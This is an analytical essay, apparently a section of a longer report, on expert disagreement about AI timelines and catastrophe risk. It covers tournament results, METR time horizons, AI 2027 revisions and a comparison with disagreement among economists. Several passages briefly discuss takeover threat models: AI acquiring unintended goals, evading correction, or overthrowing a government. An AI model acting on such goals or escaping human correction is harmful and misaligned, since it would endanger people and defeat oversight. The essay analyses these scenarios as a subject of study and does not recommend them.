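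The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to behave well until it is powerful enough to take over should make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found neither group clearly more accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The second finding is better evidence of a mistake, but the mistake is about other people. The tournament also found that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks, and the second finding makes that result weaker evidence about AI. If everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do, the people nearest the middle of the group will predict its forecasts best, whether or not the group is right about AI.

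Reasonable people with different priors could have behaved the same way. The participants spent most of their time exchanging arguments, and many had heard the main ones before. People have no reason to change their forecasts again in response to an argument they have already taken into account. The participants did learn that capable people still disagreed after careful thought. Whether that should count depends on whether they accepted those people as peers, and mostly they did not.

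The choice of participants also made people less likely to change their minds. The second study recruited sceptics who had already been through the tournament without coming to share the experts' concern. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and is a major supporter of AI safety research, recommended many of the concerned participants. Some of these participants may have had professional reasons to stay worried, just as superforecasters have reputations built on resisting dramatic predictions. Each side had only 11 people, so each median is one person's answer, and the researchers warn that chance could account for much of the ranking of the cruxes. The wide gap between the groups does not show how opinion is distributed among experts in general, because the researchers chose people whose views were far apart.

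The arguments on one or both sides may simply be weak, but these studies could not test this because they had no undecided participants. A better test would take well-informed people with no settled opinion, randomly assign them to hear equally able advocates for one side or both, and ask for their views again months later. If participants reached similar views whichever side they heard first, that would suggest the content of the arguments had persuaded them. If they kept the view they heard first, the gap between sceptics and worried people might be due in good part to whose case each had happened to hear.

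## Forecasts that can already be checked

People on both sides of the AI risk debate have made short-term forecasts, and some of these have come due and can be scored, unlike P(doom) estimates, which can't be scored yet. Most of these short-term forecasts are about how fast AI improves, so they test judgment of speed much more directly than judgment of danger.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

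By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Some of the biggest surprises were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute looked up how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
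| score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes aren't independent, because a general speed-up in AI would make all of them more likely. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the full set of results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If instead the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the factor would be only 3.7 (the experts' 8.6% for that result divided by the superforecasters' 2.3%). Even the lower factor favours the experts, though they also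 thought the Olympiad result unlikely.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their success with AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about the technology they study.

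Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

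The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. These results don't support dismissing the worried participants as bad forecasters or the sceptics as complacent ones.

The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk, however. With only 38 questions, luck makes up a good part of anyone's score, and luck hides real relationships. Roughly,

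observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If the true correlation were 0.3 and a quarter of the variation came from skill, a study should expect to observe 0.15. With 169 people, a standard significance test would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship. The overall score also mixes subjects. A participant who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen could end up looking average, even though only the AI answers have much bearing on AI risk.

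More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track how opinion changes. It surveys the same people every month for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

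In the first three rounds, the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, but individual experts disagreed widely. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

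It took little more than a year. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites a computer-checked AI proof of one of the problems. He also cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The median expert's Brier score on this question is 0.16. The score is at most 0.04 for the most confident quarter of experts and at least 0.49 for the most doubtful quarter. One question isn't enough to rank forecasters, but the error is in the same direction as in the tournament.

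When the institute first reported LEAP's results, it mistakenly wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. Suppose one expert is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose it, and otherwise expects that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although they expect very different futures. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025, after readers pointed out the error.

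In spring 2026 the panel again forecast how large AI's impact will be by 2040, which was one of its original questions. The question used a ten-level scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their old answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

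The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. News reports tend to repeat only the 2050 date. The panel answered in April and May, before AI's run of mathematical results that autumn.

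### Time horizons, forecast and measured

Many people have tried to forecast METR's time horizon, one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. Comparing a forecast for one rate with a measurement for the other can therefore produce an error of more than a factor of five.

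LEAP asked experts to forecast the horizon at 80% success. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Doubling 1.5 hours every seven months, the long-run pace of the 50% horizon since 2019, gives almost exactly the same figure. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

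Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the best-documented forecast of the time horizon at 50% success. In January 2026 the leading model's horizon was about five hours, and the trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her forecast to 24 hours to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up. By March a new Claude model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

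| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Success rate | Median forecast | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) |
| LEAP superforecasters | 80% | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) |
| LEAP public | 80% | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) |
| Cotra | 50% | 24 hours (middle 60%: 15 to 40) | 27 hours (November) |

The LEAP forecasts are very likely too low, because the 80% horizon needs to grow only another 13% between May and December to pass even the superforecasters' median. Cotra's January forecast looks good, and better than she thought in March. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 35 hours by the end of December, which is still within Cotra's range.

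LEAP's forecast for later years is harder to reconcile with the trend. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030, it would double about every three years, less than a fifth of the long-run pace. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which also implies a sharp slowdown.

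Extending the long-run average has failed because the pace keeps increasing. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) cut its estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The November figure is about 110 days.

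The horizons are much less certain than the pace at which they are growing. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. For the November result, that would give a range of 12 to 62 hours, which is wider than Cotra's.

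The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness may explain part of the rapid growth in the years when horizons were still only minutes long.

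These tasks mostly have answers a computer can check, and models do worse at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Someone who forecast the time horizon correctly could still be wrong about when AI will be able to direct research.

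### Timelines that lengthened and then shortened

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which it released in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The researchers later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ by years in a skewed distribution, so a failure to reach AGI in 2027 would not by itself refute their forecasts.

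| Date of forecast | What it says |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI; medians are later |
| around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | all the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

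An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

During 2025, AI progress fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. A reader on tdo's page pointed out that one of the scenario's curves reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. The record was still only 1.5 hours the following April. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They and several other forecasters moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025.

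The forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier. The largest change came on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

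Their biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Because speed-ups multiply, Lifland and his colleagues put AI's contribution at about 2^0.8, or 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

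The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI's share was still 80%, its contribution could be between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and a contribution of 1.2 would have been much less surprising. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

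Changing direction twice in two years is not a sign of bad forecasting. Repeated revisions in the same direction would be, because the next one would be predictable and the forecaster should have made it already. The size of the November revision is a better reason for caution, since if one heavily redacted report can make the date this much earlier, another could push it back.

### Are views on timing converging?

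On November 27, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the probability at around 20%.

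They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more computer chips. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, and the improved systems find further ways, until ten years' progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil considered the evidence too weak for much confidence that this loop would last long. Kokotajlo expected companies to fully automate AI research, more likely than not in 2027, and thought that many of AI's present weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn something, would disappear soon afterward.

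The gap between Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% is small for this field. In odds, the two differ by a factor of four, so evidence four times as probable if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%. In the 2023 study of catastrophe, the odds given by the median sceptic and the median worried participant differed by a factor of about 208. Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed that the world needs a plan at either probability. Their forecasts can soon be checked, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry about as fast as people do.

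Elsewhere, views on timing have converged only in part. LEAP's superforecasters have caught up with its experts, and on several questions about timing they now expect faster progress. But both groups' median dates for AGI are still decades away. Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040, while Kokotajlo's colleagues moved theirs closer by more than a year in a single update. Forecasters who all revise in the same direction can remain as far apart as before or move further apart.

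There is less evidence about trends in estimates of catastrophe, because the published figures come from different people answering different questions. The estimates still differ widely. In November 2026, Christiano gave a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. A month earlier, LeCun had dismissed the idea of AI ruling over people.

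In their debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether it is reassuring that current systems mostly seem nice. They could still disagree about this even if Erdil came to accept Kokotajlo's dates.

### Whether fast progress vindicates the worried

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe also expected AI to improve quickly, and it has. Williams, who is sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence, thinks the record on capabilities favours those he affectionately calls "the crazy AI people" over many of their critics. His evidence includes the 2.3% probability that superforecasters gave for the Olympiad and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

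This record is good but imperfect. People remember the 2021 scenario partly because it succeeded, and events in 2025 moved more slowly than the same author's next scenario predicted. The Olympiad result also surprised the tournament's experts, who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were.

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes even the claim about speed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI and 41 times the length of those inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives Naam some support. It found that none of six leading models met the standard the research group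 Epoch AI would expect of an employee on Epoch's real work tasks.

Under exponential growth, even ratios this large correspond to fairly short delays. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's current pace, and a factor of 111 takes about two years. So if performance on real work trails the benchmarks by a constant factor, Naam's data would push back the dates in the fast forecasts without refuting them. His stronger evidence is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into automated research.

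Williams accepts a weaker form of scepticism. He thinks the arguments against imminent superintelligence show at most that the people who predict it are wrong about speed and scale, and that even the best of these arguments leave open the possibility that AI is heading in the direction those people describe. That is a fair reading of the evidence on capabilities, but it does not extend to catastrophe, because people can agree that development is heading towards very powerful AI and still expect to control what they build.

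To conclude that fast progress will lead to catastrophe, one must also assume that AI systems will acquire goals their makers did not intend, that people will fail to notice or correct this in time, and that the systems will then be able to do irreversible harm. Proofs and coding scores are relevant to the last assumption but barely relevant to the first. The AI Futures Project's researchers argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing is not evidence for that claim.

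The speed of AI progress does matter to a forecast with a deadline. Suppose a sceptic gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and, if it does arrive, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The sceptic's overall chance of catastrophe by 2036 is 0.2%. If recent progress convinces the sceptic that powerful AI is certain to arrive in time, that chance rises fivefold to 1%, which is still far below Turner's one in three. Better evidence about speed alone cannot raise it further.

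The effect can almost disappear when the deadline is later. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If no less capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe, certainty that such AI will arrive by then would raise the sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

Faster progress could also make AI more dangerous if AI improves faster than researchers can learn to test and correct it. Many worried people have this in mind when they cite fast progress. The argument is reasonable, but it also depends on how fast safety research moves, and it is much weaker if AI speeds up that research as much as everything else.

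Fast progress could still refute the sceptics' prediction that AI would not become the main force determining the future until 2450. If companies and governments handed most of their important decisions to AI within a few years of it matching the best experts, the sceptics would have reason to raise their forecasts by much more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

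## How disagreement among economists compares

Wide disagreement about AI catastrophe would be less surprising if experts in an established field disagreed as widely about questions they had studied for decades. Economics is a good test because economists have surveyed each other since the 1970s and have recently forecast the effects of AI. But surveys of economists often measure different quantities from forecasts of catastrophe.

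### Which comparisons are fair

Most surveys of economists count how many agree with a statement. Forecasting panels measure how far apart their members' estimates are, for example in percentage points of growth. For probabilities of a catastrophe, which can be tiny, the most useful measure is the ratio between forecasters' odds.

Different measures of disagreement are not interchangeable. Two economists can agree that a minimum wage destroys jobs even if one expects it to eliminate 1% of teenage jobs and the other 10%. A small gap between central forecasts can also mean that the probabilities of an extreme outcome differ by a large factor. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how fast the US economy would grow in the five years to 2030, and the middle half of their central forecasts ran from 2% to 3% a year. Suppose that an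 economist at each end of that range is as uncertain as the typical participant, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve. The economist who forecasts 2% would then give growth above 6% a chance of about 0.03%, and the one who forecasts 3% would give it about 0.5%, which is roughly 16 times as high. Disagreement about existential catastrophe looks so large partly because it concerns an extreme outcome.

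The fairest comparison uses probabilities from people who were not selected for their opposing views. This excludes the 2023 study of sceptics and worried participants but allows the 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert's odds of human extinction were about eight times the median superforecaster's. When Karger and colleagues asked similar groups about the fastest of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, the medians were 15% and 10%, a factor of 1.6 in odds. The groups were much closer on how capable AI will be than on whether it will kill everyone, though extinction is also a far more extreme event.

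### How much economists agree

Since 2011, the University of Chicago's Clark Center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), has regularly asked a panel of leading US economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed responses to 80 questions and found that 6% of answers opposed the panel's majority view. On 32 of the questions, nobody opposed it. The panel has since grown to include European economists and has answered nearly 400 questions, with about 8% of answers opposing the majority, according to a University of Bristol economics blog.

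These figures are low partly because Gordon and Dahl did not count "uncertain" or "no opinion" as opposition, and about a quarter of the answers were one of these. For example, 54% of the panel disagreed that new Federal Reserve policies would raise growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point, and 41% were uncertain. This counted as a consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. If consensus means giving the same answer, 30% of all the answers departed from it.

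The panel was most divided on whether cheap natural gas from fracking would significantly raise US exports of goods, with almost equal shares agreeing, disagreeing and unsure. The split had no obvious partisan cause, but there was very little research on the question. When a question had a large academic literature, economists were 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain than when it had none, and 8 points less likely to oppose the majority. We would expect this if evidence brings experts together, but also if economists do more research on questions their methods can answer. Gordon and Dahl also used their own judgment to decide which literatures were large.

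They found no camps based on where economists had trained or taught. The Bet On It post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that 41 hand-picked panellists do not represent the profession. In a separate survey it cites, 49.3% of economics professors opposed a higher minimum wage, and Democrats and Republicans gave quite different answers on many questions.

Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) found more mixed results in a larger survey, *Consensus among economists 2020*. They asked members of the American Economic Association about 46 propositions and analysed more than 1,400 responses.

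| Proposition | Disagree | Agree with proviso | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration generally benefits the US economy | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce welfare | 5% | 25% | 69% |
| Climate change poses a major risk to the US economy | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| A large federal deficit harms the economy | 39% | 42% | 20% |
| In the pandemic, public health and economic well-being were in conflict | 44% | 22% | 34% |
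| Changes in total demand affect output in the short run but not the long run | 35% | 32% | 33% |

One of their measures of consensus is based on entropy. If *p* is the share of people who gave each answer, then

index = −Σ p log p / log 3.

The index is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the three answers are equally common. A split of 70%, 15% and 15% scores 0.75, which counts as consensus because it is below the limit of 0.80. Another measure is whether at least 67% fall on one side, counting "agree with proviso" as agreement. The last is whether the answers differ from an even three-way split by more than chance would explain.

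Fifteen propositions met all three standards, 14 met two and 16 met one. The survey's label for the last group, "moderate consensus", is too generous. With so many respondents, almost any departure from an even split passes the chance test, so a proposition can get that label when economists are divided almost into thirds. Even so, agreement has grown. Of the 22 propositions that economists had also considered in 1990, 2000 and 2011, two met all three standards in 1990 and seven did in 2020. Some of the growth was in agreement about values rather than facts. The share who agreed, at least with a proviso, that US incomes should be more equal rose from 68% to 86%.

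### The minimum wage

Economists have argued about the minimum wage for generations and have collected a great deal of data on it. In the simplest model of a labour market, a minimum above the going wage makes employers hire fewer people. But if employers have enough power to hold wages down, a moderate minimum can raise pay without reducing employment. Economists can't tell from theory alone which model fits a given market.

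In the early 1980s, the standard estimate from national data was that raising the minimum wage by 10% would cut teenage employment by about 1%. Such estimates compare years with a higher minimum to years with a lower one, so they can mix the effect of the law with that of a recession. David Card and Alan Krueger tried to avoid this problem by comparing fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. They surveyed about 400 restaurants before and after the rise. The average New Jersey restaurant gained the equivalent of 0.6 full-time workers, while the average Pennsylvania restaurant lost 2.2. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania, the rise did not reduce employment at these restaurants and may have added the equivalent of about 2.8 full-time workers at each.

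David Neumark and William Wascher challenged Card and Krueger's result with payroll records that showed job losses in New Jersey. Card and Krueger then used government payroll data and found little effect in either direction. Later researchers applied the same idea to many more borders and laws. In 2019, Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 increases in state minimum wages and found that the number of jobs lost below each new minimum roughly equaled the number gained at or just above it. In 2022, Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the US literature and found that nearly four in five studies reported some job loss.

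The survey of economists records how opinion moved over these decades. The proposition was that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers:

| Year | Disagree | Agree with proviso | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 62.8% |
| 2000 | 26.5% | 27.9% | 45.6% |
| 2011 | 25.5% | 34.5% | 40.0% |
| 2020 | 35.0% | 35.1% | 29.8% |

Agreement fell most in the decade of Card and Krueger's study, which fits the opinion in Angry Bear's *Economists' Views* that their work changed economists' minds. But the survey drew a new sample each time, so younger economists may have replaced older ones who never changed their minds.

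Better methods reduced economists' agreement about the minimum wage, because the old consensus was stronger than the evidence for it, but they also narrowed the range of serious answers. The debate over moderate increases is now mostly about whether job losses are close to zero or modest. Larger increases remain more contested, especially where wages are low, because economists have fewer of them to study. The survey's wording hides this progress, since someone who expects a tiny loss of jobs and someone who expects a huge one can both agree with its statement.

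### How much of the dispute is about values

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 public economists at 40 leading US universities to separate facts from values. They asked for numerical estimates, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on teenage jobs. They also asked whether respondents supported each of 13 policies, and how they weighed equality against efficiency and individual against social responsibility.

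The median labour economist thought that a 10% rise in the minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from a 3% cut to no effect. The economists disagreed much more about whether to raise the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), the median was 50 and the middle half ranged from 37 to 76. On most of the policies, economists' positions followed their values more closely than their estimates.

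An example shows how both values and facts could matter. Suppose that 25 of every 100 working teenagers earn the minimum wage, that any lost jobs are theirs, and that the minimum wage rises by 10%. On the median estimate, one of the 25 loses a job and the other 24 earn 10% more, so the group's total pay rises by 5.6%. Two economists who accept this estimate can still disagree about whether the gain to 24 people justifies the loss to one. On the estimate of a 3% cut in teenage employment, three lose their jobs and the group's total pay falls by 3.2%. Economists who care only about total pay could therefore disagree about the increase solely because they accept different estimates.

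The survey probably overstates the role of values. Fuchs and his colleagues found that respondents had interpreted even a simple question about wealth in different ways, which weakens any link the survey finds between estimates and policy views. Answers about values can also reflect beliefs about facts, since someone who thinks redistribution does great economic damage may put less weight on equality for that reason.

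Values played only a small part in the podcast arguments about existential risk, but labour economics suggests they would matter more in a dispute over AI policy.

### Agreement is not certainty

Disagreement among experts is different from the uncertainty each expert has, although people often treat the spread of their forecasts as a measure of how uncertain the future is. For example, ten forecasters who all predict growth of 2.5% agree perfectly, but they are all very uncertain if each thinks anything from 0% to 5% is quite possible. If half predict 1% and half 4%, and each is sure of being right to within half a point, they disagree sharply despite their confidence.

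In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared disagreement with uncertainty using a quarterly survey of US forecasters that began in 1968 and is now the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Participants give both a single best forecast and probabilities for a range of outcomes. Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the spread of the best forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty that forecasters themselves reported. Forecasters share most of their data and many of their methods, so they can have similar best guesses without much confidence in them.

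A panel can also agree and be wrong. In November 2007 the survey's median forecast was that the US economy would grow by about 2.5% in 2008. A recession began the following month, and by the end of 2008 output was lower than a year earlier. Opinion on policy can be just as unreliable. In the 2000 round of the survey that Geide-Stevenson and her co-author repeated in 2020, 72% of economists agreed, fully or with provisos, that the Federal Reserve should manage the business cycle and that governments should avoid activist spending and tax policies. In 2020, 67% disagreed. Some economists may have changed their minds because interest rates near zero had left the Federal Reserve with less room to act, but the earlier majority was a poor guide to what economists would think after a financial crisis.

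Experts can also disagree by more than their own stated uncertainty allows. Fuchs and colleagues asked economists for a 95% range around each estimate, meaning a range they thought had only a 5% chance of excluding the true value. For most questions, even the value that fell inside the most ranges lay outside many others. So many of these economists were overconfident, whatever the right answers are.

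### Forecasts of what AI will do to the economy

The study by Karger and colleagues is the most directly comparable, because it collected probabilities from several groups on a subject close to AI risk. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast the US economy. They first gave overall forecasts, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

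| Median forecast for 2050 | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid AI | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth here is the yearly average over the five years before 2050, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In 2025 the figures were 2.4% and 62.6%. In the economists' rapid scenario, growth is one percentage point higher than in their overall forecast, and the economy would be 25% larger by 2050. They expected AI to account for roughly half of the fall in participation in that scenario, or about 10 million jobs.

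Every group's median forecast was far below the growth of around 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. This may partly reflect who took part and how the survey was designed. The organisers invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The people who expect the most dramatic change may be missing. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which could have drawn forecasts towards past trends.

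Forecasts varied more within each group than between the groups. For growth in 2050, the economists' and AI experts' median overall forecasts were half a percentage point apart, while the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 2.1% to 5.5%. Individuals were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 and 45.5% to 61% for participation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

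### What remains after people agree about AI's abilities

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and hardly at all about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

- 78.7% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
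- 4.9% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 16.1% came from disagreement about growth within a scenario.
- 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was.

Disagreement therefore made up 16.4% of the variance, and about 98% of that disagreement remained once the scenario was fixed. This is because changing the chances of the scenarios has little effect on expected growth. On average, the economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios chances of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%, and their median growth forecasts were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28% and the other two shrank in proportion, expected growth would rise only to 2.6%. The LEAP panel provides some support, since its economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20% instead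 of 10% but also forecast growth of 2.5%.

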